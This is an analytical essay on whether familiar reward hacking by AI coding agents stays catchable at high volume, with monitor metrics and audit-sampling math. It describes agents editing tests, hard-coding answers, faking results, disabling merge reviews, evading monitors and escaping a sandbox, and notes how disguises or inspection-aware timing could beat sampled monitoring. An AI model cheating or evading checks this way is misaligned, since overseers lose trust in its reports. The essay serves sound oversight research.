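# Whether familiar cheating by AI agents stays manageable at high volume and speed

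## Familiar cheating and the two claims about scale

Reward hacking means raising a measured score without doing the work that the score stands for. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program or a second model scores each attempt and the training favours whatever scored well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is finding ways to collect high reward in training without achieving the intended outcome. People also use the term for the same conduct when a model is in everyday use, where the score may just be a set of passing tests.

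Familiar cheating is gaming a task with a trick that people have already documented, such as editing the tests or inventing a result. Much of the reward hacking that researchers report in coding work is of this kind. People disagree about what happens when AI systems write a great deal of software and nobody reads it as they work. Some expect familiar cheating to become dangerous at that point, while others expect it to stay easy to catch because the tools for catching it can scale up too.

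An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model receives a task, writes a command, receives the output, and writes the next command. These commands can read files, change them and run programs. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), the loop continued until the model finished or fifteen minutes had passed. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including its instructions, any visible reasoning, and every action and result. An agent normally submits changes to a shared code base as a pull request, a proposal that somebody reviews before it becomes part of the product.

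### Four cheats in one small task

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a set of programming problems on which cheating is easy. The agent works in a folder with four files: the problem statement, a solution template, a list of test cases with their expected outputs, and a script that runs the solution on those cases. It can read, change and run all of them. For example, a problem might ask for a program that prints how many primes there are up to a given number, with 10, 100 and 1,000 as the test cases and 4, 25 and 168 as the expected outputs.

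An agent that cannot get its program to work can edit the test files. It can rewrite the test script so that every case passes, or replace the expected answers with its program's output.

An agent can also leave the tests alone and hard-code the answers, for example by printing 4 if the input is 10 and 25 if it is 100. The test script then runs as intended and reports success, but the program does not work for other inputs, such as 50. To expose this, Gabor and colleagues held back 30 percent of the original test cases (at most ten per problem) and did not tell the agents about them.

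Skipping a verification step is a less conspicuous form of cheating. For example, an agent might be told to test its program on a very large number before submitting it, because a slow program counts as a failure, but submit it without running the test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case with more at stake, adapted from the company's internal incident log. After a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, the agent tried again with an option that turns off verification.

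Finally, the agent can write "all tests pass" when it never ran them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research lab Transluce, includes the lab's instructions for an AI judge that checks such claims. The judge looks for a test command in the trajectory, and if there is none, the claim has no support.

A false report fits the word "score" less neatly than editing or hard-coding does, because it fools a person rather than a script. In practice, agents mix these cheats. One agent in Thaman's tests had to prepare data, select features, split the data, train a model and evaluate it. It read the script that would check its submission and found that the script looked only for three numbers in a report and a model file. So it made up three plausible numbers and saved an empty file. In its visible reasoning, the agent described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission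 given time constraints" and did not mention cheating.

Some cases are hard to classify even when the kind of cheating is familiar. One solution in EvilGenie worked out the true answer by brute force for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for everything larger, guessing that most large test cases had the answer 0. Gabor and colleagues counted this as misaligned behaviour but declined to call it reward hacking, since it might have been the agent's best effort at a problem it could not solve. A few of their problems had faulty tests that accepted only one arbitrary answer when many were correct, so an agent could hardly pass without hard-coding that answer.

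### What familiarity buys an overseer

All four tricks are older than language models. Students hard-code answers to get past automatic graders, programmers on forums trade ways around tests they can't pass, and textbooks on software testing warn against tests that cannot fail. Git, the program that most developers use to track changes, has a documented option, `--no-verify`, for skipping the checks that run before a change is recorded. Volkswagen gave test cases special treatment on an industrial scale by selling diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced exhaust pollution only while the test lasted.

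The tricks are known, so an overseer can list them in advance. Gabor and colleagues flagged any edit to the two test files, a check that needs no intelligence. Transluce named `--no-verify` in its instructions. Thaman's benchmark applies fixed rules to the log of commands and file accesses and sorts the cheating it finds into six categories: reading leaked answers, tampering with the checker, forging or skipping steps, exploiting weaknesses in how the grader reads the output, tailoring the program to the visible tests, and disrupting the evaluation so that it cannot return a bad score.

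According to the argument, the overseer can also recognise a familiar trick on sight. Gabor and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. Thaman cautions that fixed rules may miss new exploits by future models. A list of known cheats therefore needs updating, though familiarity is still useful for catching old tricks.

The third supposed advantage, that familiar cheats bring an agent only a limited gain, seems the shakiest. An agent that fakes a test result gains only that result, without breaking into anything or acquiring money or access. But the limit depends much more on what the result is used for than on the trick itself. Nothing depends on the prime counter, but a payments system might depend on the next program, and the agent could fake that program's tests with the same three lines.

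### The two claims

The experiments above are small. For example, Gabor and colleagues gave each agent ten minutes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes agents that may act for hours, days or even weeks, and a longer run contains more actions among which to hide a dishonest one. The number of runs has also grown. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* mentions one engineer, Martin Emde, who had started 2,425 agent sessions since the previous December. If it took ten minutes to read each trajectory carefully, reading all of his would take about 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Agents produce work faster than people can read it, and hiring more readers would only delay the problem.

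Severe misconduct was uncommon in the real coding sessions Transluce studied (each of two kinds appeared in about 2 percent of the public sessions). Transluce argues that even a low rate per session yields a large number of incidents, because agents write a large and growing share of the code that companies run. One of the two kinds was monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its own work, for instance by disabling tests or merging a pull request without authorization. Monitor evasion may matter more to the worry about scale than the number of incidents does, because an agent that switches off a check also makes its later cheating harder to find.

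OpenAI's post on long-running models adds that running longer gives a model more opportunities to do something unwanted, and that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to a result nobody would have approved. On this view, a safeguard that checks only whether the next action is allowed will miss the combined effect of the actions.

Together these make a strong case. A familiar trick is easy to recognise only if someone looks at it. If agents take thousands of actions and submit code that no one reads, a faked result enters the product and later work builds on it. By the time the fault shows, it may be hard to tell which run caused it. Even a simple, well-known cheat can cause this. However, OpenAI was writing about failures its earlier evaluations had not captured, some of them much stranger than an edited test file, so its post supports the point about length better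 than it supports any claim about familiar tricks.

Those who are confident that familiar cheating will stay manageable at scale rely on automated monitoring in place of human readers. In its August 2026 post on pacing development, OpenAI says it expects models to do most security work soon, and that this will let monitoring and its other safeguards scale with the capability of the models they guard against. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitoring meant to alert responders before an incident escalates. The company also sends a random 5 percent of the activity that passes its first screen for further review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automated check on the agent's commands matched or beat human approval on every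 measure the company tried, and that it did as well late in a long session as early on.

The best version of this case goes a little beyond what either company says. Someone has to describe a known trick only once, and a monitor can then look for it in every run, applying the same check to the two-thousandth trajectory as to the first. Each time agents repeat the trick, the monitor has another chance to detect it, so on this view high volume partly helps detection.

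Both companies are reporting on their own products, and their safeguards only partly target familiar cheating. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's reviewing models look for deception and attempts to manipulate evaluations. Anthropic's check targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. In the design Anthropic first described, edits to files inside the project skip the check, on the reasoning that people can review them later through version control. Test files are normally inside the project, so an agent could have rewritten the prime counter's tests with a simple file edit without triggering the check. Anthropic says that its system does not eliminate risk and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

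### Measuring a monitor

Comparing the two claims requires a few quantities. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agent runs contain cheating, so the prevalence of cheating is 2 percent. A monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads trajectories or single actions and flags the suspicious ones. If it reads all 1,000 runs and flags 16 of the 20 with cheating, its recall is 80 percent and its miss rate (which Anthropic calls the false-negative rate) is 20 percent. If it also flags 49 of the 980 runs without cheating, its false positive rate is 5 percent. Of the 65 flagged runs, 16 contain cheating, so the monitor's precision is about a quarter. Precision is low even though the monitor is fairly good, because runs without cheating are much more common than runs with it.

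Coverage is the share of all agent activity that any reviewer or monitor looks at. If the same monitor reads only half of the runs, picked at random, it will flag about 8 of the 20 cheats, because its recall of 80 percent applies only to the runs it reads. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its earlier monitoring had not covered all of its training and other runs that used tools.

Recall is also harder to measure than the example suggests, because missed cases go unflagged and in practice nobody would know that there were 20 cases to find. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, created *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 labelled agent transcripts, largely for this reason. METR had found that AI monitors helped detect such incidents, but it had limited means of measuring their accuracy without public examples whose true status was known.

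The last quantity is delay, the time between an action and the moment when someone can respond to it.

### Detection and interception

Detection is learning that a kind of cheating occurs. Interception is stopping a particular instance before it does harm. The two come apart quickly as numbers grow. Let agents use one trick 100 times, and let the monitor catch each use with a probability of 80 percent, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 escape is 0.2 to the power of 100, which is zero for every practical purpose, so the overseer will certainly learn of the trick. About 20 uses still get through. With 10,000 uses, detection is no more certain than it already was, and about 2,000 get through. (The assumption of independence is generous. If some disguise beats the monitor once, it may beat it every time, and then detection can fail as well.)

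The confident side is mostly right about detection when it says that known tricks cannot stay hidden at high volume. The worried side is also right that the number of successful cheats grows with volume, which is a claim about interception. Both claims can be true at the same recall.

Interception also depends on timing. Anthropic's check judges an action before it executes, so a correct verdict stops the action. A monitor that reads the trajectory afterwards can still prevent harm if its delay is shorter than the time the harm takes to occur. OpenAI's agents once escaped their sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and later broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. When OpenAI replayed the record of that incident, its newer monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens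 AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That would have left time to respond, but a false "all tests pass" may leave almost none if a program merges the pull request as soon as it reads those words.

Detecting cheating is useful even when it is too late to stop it, because the overseer can change the conditions for every later run. In another of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. It came across a folder of the grader's files, found the answers there and copied them. It was too late to do anything about that run, but after Thaman removed the agent's access to the folder, the same agent did the search honestly.

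## From a low rate to a large number of cases

The number of cheats that get through depends first on how often agents cheat. Published rates range from zero to more than a third of coding sessions, partly because researchers count different things and partly because agents behave differently across settings.

### Rates in real coding sessions

Transluce's study of 8,600 coding sessions provides the most direct count from everyday work. More than half the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs from open-source developers who agreed to share them. The rest came from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

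A language model, Claude Opus 5, read the transcripts and judged them by a written procedure. To find monitor evasion, it listed the checks that applied to the work, looked for an action that weakened one of them, and dismissed the case if the user had knowingly approved that action. Overselling means telling the user that work is more complete or better verified than the record supports. To find it, the model compared the agent's claims with the output of the agent's commands. The model called a case severe if the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code reaching production, or if the conduct was flagrant, such as making up an approval.

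Transluce particularly wanted to avoid false alarms among the severe cases. While refining the procedure, it had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue as strongly as it could that the behaviour was absent from a case the judge had called severe, and then decide whether the verdict should stand. Transluce's researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the procedure again. Since the second model looked only at severe verdicts, it could catch false alarms but not cases the judge had missed. Transluce also told the judge to treat a case as not severe if the transcript was unclear. Both choices make the severe rates more likely to be too low than too high.

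| Source of sessions | Behaviour | Sessions judged | Any case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | Monitor evasion | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Transluce's own | Overselling | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Pooling the two sources would bring severe monitor evasion down to about 1.1 percent. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half. Without that user's cases, the SWE-chat rate would be a little over 1 percent. Transluce suggests that this user's explicit review rules may be the reason, since an agent can only evade checks that exist. A careful project can therefore show a higher rate than a careless one. *SWE-chat* (2026), the paper that introduced the collection, describes the developers who share their logs as early adopters who may not represent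 all users of coding agents.

A case can be severe without doing much harm. In one session, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented all sixteen answers and saved them in a file that later agents would treat as settled. Transluce counted this as severe because it was flagrant, but the user noticed and could easily revert the file. In another session, an agent removed the rule that required a review before merging, merged its own code, and put the rule back. The code then went live automatically, though only on a test system. The two sessions count equally in the 2 percent figures.

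In a second field study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a broader definition. They searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to what an agent had done, and found 16,118. In 22.6 percent of these, the agent had misreported its own work, which is roughly one false report for every six sessions. The true rate of cheating could be higher or lower, because many of these reports may have been honest mistakes, such as declaring success too early, and the data exclude false reports that developers never noticed. The figure also isn't fully independent of Transluce's result, because 5,785 of the sessions came from SWE-chat.

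### Rates in controlled tests

In a controlled test, the experimenter knows what the agent was supposed to do and can log everything it did. Thaman gave 13 models four families of six-step tasks and found exploit rates from 0 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) to 13.9 percent (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). Training seems to matter a great deal. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1-Zero but relied much less on reinforcement learning, cheated in 0.6 percent of cases. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so Thaman doesn't attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning.

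The two Claude models never cheated on the original tasks, but with a test of this size, the 95 percent confidence intervals for their cheating rates still reach up to 1.3 percent, which would allow as many as 13,000 cheats per million comparable tasks. Both models did cheat on harder versions of the tasks, at rates of 1.8 and 1.2 percent. These versions had the same shortcuts, but an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Either model's increase in cheating could be due to chance, though none of the 13 models cheated less on the harder versions.

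Thaman also linked tasks into chains, so that each task needed the output of the one before. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, then jumped to an average of 8.1 percent at five and levelled off. Thaman explains the jump by noting that the fifth step is the first whose result the agent can't check, because the grader uses hidden data or measurements. An agent that can't tell whether honest work will pass has more reason to fake it. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. If this explanation is right, the chance of cheating depends on what a step requires, and multiplying the number of steps by a fixed rate could give a badly wrong estimate of the number of cases.

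METR (2026) ran into a related problem in June when it tried to measure how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was. METR's measure, the 50 percent time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

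METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours). Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating also left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, which implies that every attempt at those tasks involved cheating, a pattern that an average rate across all tasks would not show. METR also says that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a model doesn't have one fixed rate.

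### Why collected incidents give no rate

The online database rewardhacking.org lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, according to *3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration*, a guide for users of OpenAI's coding agent. The reports come from public posts on GitHub, Hacker News, LessWrong and X between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model sorted them by type and severity, but the database doesn't establish that every report is genuine.

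Most of the reports are not about familiar cheating. The largest category, at 43.4 percent, is overeagerness, where an agent does the task and then takes further, unauthorised actions. Reward hacking makes up 6.0 percent and test tampering 1.2 percent (about 43 reports). These shares don't show that test tampering is rare, because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a weakened test, which they may not even notice.

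Calculating a rate from the reports also requires knowing how many sessions they came from. If the 3,607 reports came from ten million sessions, the rate would be 0.04 percent; if they came from a billion, 0.0004 percent. Both figures assume that everyone who saw an agent misbehave wrote about it publicly.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller, more detailed collection of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR gathered them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions but kept only the ones that looked most interesting in a quick review. Companies shared two cases anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. That split may reflect how much each company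 publishes rather than how its agents behave. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. MIT gives a similar warning about its analysis of the AI Incident Database, where reporting is voluntary.

Collections like these are better evidence of what agents do than of how often they do it. No agent in METR's 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the record of its actions, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. This finding supports the view that familiar cheating will stay manageable, but it may not stay true. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

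### From a rate to a count

If each of N sessions has a probability p of containing a cheat, the expected number of sessions with cheating is N × p. At the 1.9 percent rate of severe monitor evasion that Transluce found in SWE-chat, a million sessions would contain 1,000,000 × 0.019 = 19,000 cases. This calculation holds even if cheats cluster, but it assumes that the million sessions resemble those in SWE-chat. The severe rate in Transluce's own sessions was below 0.05 percent, which would give fewer than 500 cases in a million sessions.

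A different formula gives the chance that at least one cheat occurs. Suppose an agent takes N actions and each has an independent probability p of being a cheat. The probability that all of them are honest is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one cheat is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1 in 100,000, that chance is about 9.5 percent over 10,000 actions and about 63 percent over 100,000.

The result depends heavily on the rate per action. An early release of *SWE-chat* contained 6,000 sessions and 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 calls per session. If severe monitor evasion were equally likely at every call, a rate of 1.9 percent per session would mean about one case in 3,100 calls. A run of 10,000 calls would then have a 96 percent chance of at least one case.

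Real cheats probably aren't independent. An agent might, for example, fake one result and then write several false reports to match it. For the same average number of cheats, this clustering makes a run with no cheating more likely. If the agent that cheats on one action in 100,000 did so in bursts of ten, only about 1 percent of runs of 10,000 actions would contain any cheating, compared with 9.5 percent if its cheats were independent.

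To get from cases to harm, one has to allow for the cases that someone catches in time:

expected uncaught harm = N × p × (1 − recall) × harm per case

Recall here means the share of cases that someone catches before they do harm. If recall is 80 percent, 3,800 of the 19,000 cases get through. If each one takes two hours to repair, the total is 7,600 hours. The last term should be the average harm of the cases that get through, which may be higher than the average over all cases if the worst cheats are also the hardest to spot.

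The formula also shows how much safeguards would have to improve as volume grows. If the number of sessions grew tenfold, recall would have to rise from 80 to 98 percent to keep uncaught cases at 3,800. Another tenfold increase would require 99.8 percent. Lowering p works just as well and may be easier. Thaman reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent by restricting access to files, checking individual steps and protecting the grader, without a significant loss in completed tasks. A reduction of that size would offset an eightfold increase in volume.

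### If useful work grows as fast as cheating

A count of 19,000 sounds alarming, but a million sessions also produce a lot of useful work. If each session produces work worth w on average, the harm per unit of useful work is:

N × p × (1 − recall) × harm per case ÷ (N × w) = p × (1 − recall) × harm per case ÷ w

Ten times as many sessions bring ten times as much harm and ten times as much useful work, so the balance between them stays the same. People similarly judge road safety by deaths per kilometre travelled, because more traffic normally means more crashes. Human programmers also skip tests and overstate their progress. Transluce and Thaman didn't measure how often people would do so on the same work, so their rates can't show whether giving the work to agents makes things worse.

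This seems to me a complete answer to anyone who argues only from the size of the count.

The calculation works only if the other quantities stay the same as volume grows, and they may not. Tang and colleagues found that the overall rate of developer objections fell over time while false reports made up a growing share of them, so it is unclear whether false reports became more or less common per session. Thaman's results on harder tasks suggest that p could rise if people give better agents more difficult work.

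The work counted as valuable also has to have been done. Suppose a company measures useful work by counting the tasks its agents report as finished. A successful cheat then counts as a benefit and not as a harm, so the ratio of benefits to harms improves as cheating becomes more common. This distortion can be large. Counting cheats as successes multiplied METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon by more than twenty.

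### When the count matters

More useful work elsewhere can't make up for some harms, such as when an agent skips a check and destroys the only copy of a customer's records. Such cases seem to be a minority. In Tang and colleagues' data, 90.5 percent of episodes took up developers' effort or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage to a system. That figure is fairly uncertain, because their AI judge matched the human experts' severity labels only 64 percent of the time. But where even one loss is unacceptable, the chance of at least one loss matters more than the harm per unit of work, and that chance rises with volume.

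Shared systems break the proportionality in a different way. Suppose each session has a small chance of shutting down a service that all N users depend on. The number of shutdowns and the number of people each one affects both grow with N, so total harm grows with N², while useful work grows only with N. Doubling the number of users doubles the harm per unit of work, even though no agent has become less honest.

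The attack on Hugging Face shows how far the harm from one event can spread. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a test, and they took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They also compromised credentials on four other platforms. The harm fell on companies that were not running the test. The case is weaker evidence about familiar cheating, because the agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

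Damage can also build up in code. Suppose agents leave 10 hidden faults a month in a company's software and its engineers can repair 12. If the agents' output doubles to 20 faults a month and the number of engineers stays the same, the backlog grows by 8 a month and reaches 96 after a year. It keeps growing even if the agents' output doesn't increase again. A disabled test is especially harmful because it also fails to catch mistakes in later changes. However, many faults may disappear before they can accumulate. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of SWE-chat in which only 44 percent of agent-written code survived into the final version of a change.

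Finally, a few cases may account for most of the harm. Imagine that 18,999 of the 19,000 cases cost $100 each and the last one costs $50 million, perhaps because the faked test belonged to a payments system. The average is then about $2,700 per case. Researchers running a study the size of Transluce's would find about 95 cases and would have only a 0.5 percent chance of finding the expensive one. They would most likely conclude that a cheat costs $100, and a company that had run a few thousand sessions would probably have concluded the same from experience.

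## What checking a sample can and cannot find

A company that cannot read every run can read a sample and judge the rest from those. Manufacturers adopted this approach decades ago. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST, describes how the American military used it for bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but shipping them untested could have been disastrous in battle. The engineer Harold Dodge proposed testing a random sample from each lot and accepting or rejecting the whole lot based on the result.

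AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American accountants' institute, describes a method it calls discovery sampling, which auditors use when they expect no errors. The auditor takes a sample large enough that, if the error rate were intolerable, at least one error would very probably appear in it. If the intolerable rate is 5 percent and the auditor accepts a 5 percent risk of missing it, the sample needs 59 items.

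### Finding at least one case

Suppose agents cheat in k runs. A reviewer reads a random share f of all runs and recognises a share r of the cheats in them. The reviewer then catches any given case with probability f × r. All k cases escape with probability (1 − f × r)^k, so the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f × r)^k

If the reviewer reads 1 percent of runs and recognises 80 percent of cheats, f × r is 0.008.

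| Cases of cheating | Chance of finding at least one | Cases expected to get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 7.7% | 9.9 |
| 100 | 55% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 99.97% | 992 |

If there are 1,000 cases of cheating, the reviewer is practically certain to learn that agents cheat, but catches only about eight of those cases. The reviewer reads about two more without recognising them as cheating, and the other 990 or so go unread.

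The chance of discovery depends almost entirely on f × r × k, the number of cheating cases the reviewer can expect to catch. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, gives a rule of thumb for checking election results, which is to test enough precincts to expect three corrupted ones at the level of fraud you want to detect. The chance of finding none is then about e^(−3), or 5 percent. With f × r at 0.008, the reviewer would need to check 375 cases to expect to catch three.

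Rivest points out that a flat 1 percent audit is adequate only if at least about 300 items are bad, even if the test never errs. In his example, a cheat has corrupted 10 of a county's 400 precincts. Officials would have to check 103 precincts for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one corrupted precinct. If they checked 1 percent, or four precincts, the chance would be about 10 percent.

High volume helps detection. If one run in 1,000 contains cheating, a company with a million runs has 1,000 cases and will find some of them in a 1 percent sample. A small team with 1,000 runs has one case and will almost certainly miss it at the same sampling rate. Rivest, writing about election audits, had to assume an opponent who corrupts as few precincts as the plan requires. An agent that fakes a test because the honest route is hard has no such reason for restraint, and it will probably do the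 same on the next hard task. None of this helps if one case is enough to do the damage. Rivest says that to detect any fraud at all, officials would in the worst case have to test everything.

Random selection gives each case an independent chance of being read, but a disguise that fools the reviewer once may do so every time. Suppose the reviewer always misses one disguise in five, and all 1,000 cases use a disguise the reviewer misses. The chance of finding a case is then zero, whereas it would be 99.97 percent if the reviewer missed each case independently with a one-in-five chance.

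### A fixed share or a fixed number

The cases in these examples arrive over time, so it matters how many occur before the reviewer finds one. If the reviewer always reads the same share of runs, the average number of cases up to and including the first one found is 1 ÷ (f × r), which is 125 here. Half the time the reviewer finds one by the 87th case, and about one time in twenty it takes more than 373 cases. These figures don't depend on the number of runs per day.

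If the reviewer can read only n of the N runs each day, the share f is n ÷ N and the average becomes N ÷ (n × r), which grows in proportion to volume.

| Runs per day | Cases up to first discovery, reviewing 1% of runs | Cases up to first discovery, reviewing 1,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 125 | 125 |
| 1,000,000 | 125 | 1,250 |
| 10,000,000 | 125 | 12,500 |

A review team of fixed size can still learn about cheating when the number of runs is high. If 0.1 percent of runs contain a cheat, a team that reviews 1,000 runs a day with 80 percent recall will find 0.8 cases a day on average, or one every 30 hours, however many runs there are. The sample size needed to detect a given rate hardly depends on the size of the population. Rivest compares this to looking for black grains in well-mixed sand, where a handful is as informative about a beach as about a bucket. In one of the AICPA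 guide's illustrations, an auditor needs a sample of 93 items whether the population is 5,000 or 100,000.

But in those 30 hours, agents doing ten million runs a day will have cheated about 12,500 times. A reviewer who reads 1 percent of the runs as they finish would find the first case after about 18 minutes, but would have to read 100,000 runs a day.

Much of the dispute about scale comes from different assumptions about how sampling is done. People who expect sampling to keep up assume that a fixed share of activity is checked, while those who expect it to fail usually picture a fixed number of human readers, and each group is right about the arrangement it has in mind. The random 5 percent that OpenAI passes on for further review is a fixed share, and at 80 percent recall that review would find an average of one case in 25. The share stays fixed only if reviewing capacity grows with the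 agents' activity, which is easier to arrange when the reviewer is a language model than when it is a person.

In 1943 Dodge proposed a way to inspect fewer items on a production line, as Hryniewicz recounts in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (2011). Inspectors check every item until they have seen a set number in a row without a defect. They then check only a share of the items until they find a defect, and then return to checking everything. If the share is 1 percent and the required run is 500 items, Dodge's formula gives an inspection rate of about 1.6 percent when one item in 1,000 is defective, and 61 percent when one in 100 is. Inspection increases as quality falls, and nobody needs to know the defect rate in advance.

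For agents, this would mean reading every run after each discovery, which is realistic only with an automated reviewer. Dodge's calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every defect and that defects occur independently. Under those assumptions, at most about 0.5 percent of the items leaving the line in this example would be defective, whatever the defect rate. Hryniewicz describes a much worse case, in which an "evil demon" knows the stage of inspection and makes only bad items while inspectors are sampling and only good ones while they check everything. Up to 16.5 percent of the output in the same example could then be defective. An agent that cheats simply because a task is hard does not behave this way, but one that could tell when people were reading every run might come close.

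### What a clean sample proves

A random sample in which reviewers find no cheating still puts an upper limit on how common cheating is likely to be. If the true rate of cheating is v, the chance that n random reviews all find none is (1 − v)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for v gives a 95 percent upper limit of roughly 3 ÷ n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this calculation, called the rule of three, to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. In their case n is the number of operations, which should be above 30.

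If reviewers check 3,000 agent actions and find no cheating, the rate of cheating is probably below about 0.1 percent. The table that the US food safety inspectorate, FSIS, uses to plan its sampling has almost the same figure. According to its *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), inspectors need 2,995 samples for a 95 percent chance of finding a violation that affects 0.1 percent of products. But in ten million actions, a rate of 0.1 percent would still mean 10,000 cases of cheating. To lower that limit to 100 cases, reviewers would need to check 300,000 actions and find no cheating.

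If reviewers catch only a fraction r of the cheating they check, the upper limit on the cheating rate after n clean reviews rises to 3 ÷ (n × r). At 80 percent recall, 3,000 clean reviews are consistent with up to 12,500 cases in ten million actions, and at 30 percent recall with up to about 33,000. If recall is unknown, so is the limit, because reviewers who cannot recognise a trick will keep reporting clean reviews however often it occurs.

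Auditors separate these two sources of error. Sampling risk is the chance that the sample differs from the whole. *AS 2315*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, defines nonsampling risk as everything else, including an auditor's failure to recognise a misstatement in a document he has examined. A larger sample reduces sampling risk but not failures of recognition, which can occur even if the auditor examines every item. The AICPA adds that no sampling method lets the auditor measure nonsampling risk. Both bodies believe that good planning and supervision can make it negligible. That may be fair for invoices, which auditors have studied for a century, but it would be rash to assume it for agent trajectories without testing the reviewers on known cases.

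A clean sample is also evidence only about the population it was drawn from. The AICPA gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a company has billed all its shipments. The auditor cannot find out by sampling bills, because an unbilled shipment has no bill to sample. Similarly, a reviewer who samples pull requests waiting for approval will never see code that an agent merged without asking. The reviewer should sample from a record that the agent cannot avoid leaving, such as the list of all changes to the product.

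The rate of cheating may also change when a company replaces the model behind its agents or rewrites their instructions. After such a change, three thousand reviews from last month that found no cheating don't set an upper limit on this month's rate.

### Near-copies and the choice of unit

The rule of three applies to independent reviews. Suppose the 3,000 clean reviews cover 100 actions from each of 30 runs. If the agent was honest on one action in a run, it was probably honest on the next, so reviewing the hundredth action adds much less information than reviewing the first. AICPA gives a similar warning about auditors who check all the vouchers from three days of the year. Their sample is three days out of 250, even though they may have read hundreds of vouchers.

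Survey statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of items taken from each group, and ρ measures how alike the items in a group are, from 0 (no more alike than any other two) to 1 (identical). If m is 100 and ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 reviews are equivalent to about 275 independent ones. The upper limit on the rate rises from 0.1 to about 1.1 percent, so there could be as many as 109,000 cases in ten million actions. If the actions in each run were identical, the reviews would be equivalent to only 30 independent ones, and the limit would be about 10 percent. Separate runs can also be near-copies of one another, for example when a company gives the same model the same kind of task thousands of times.

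Spreading the sample over many runs avoids most of this. A reviewer could pick 3,000 single actions from 3,000 different runs. This also helps with bursts of cheating. Suppose a run contains ten cheating actions. A reviewer who reads 1 percent of runs in full has a 1 percent chance of reading that run. Reading a random 1 percent of all actions takes about as much work, but gives a 9.6 percent chance of landing on at least one of the ten.

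However, a single action may be impossible to judge by itself. An edit that replaces an expected answer in a test file looks suspicious on its own, but to check the sentence "all tests pass", a reviewer has to search the rest of the run for a test command. AICPA advises choosing the sampling unit according to what the audit test is meant to establish. On that principle, reviewers would sample single actions to find edited tests and skipped checks, and whole runs to find false reports.

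Reviewers should also choose actions at random rather than at regular intervals. AICPA describes a construction payroll listed in teams of ten, each with a crew leader and nine workers. An auditor who picks every tenth name will get either all the crew leaders or none. Agent runs also follow a regular order, with reading early, editing in the middle and the report at the end. A reviewer who always read the last action would see thousands of reports without seeing an edited test.

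### Reading the risky runs first

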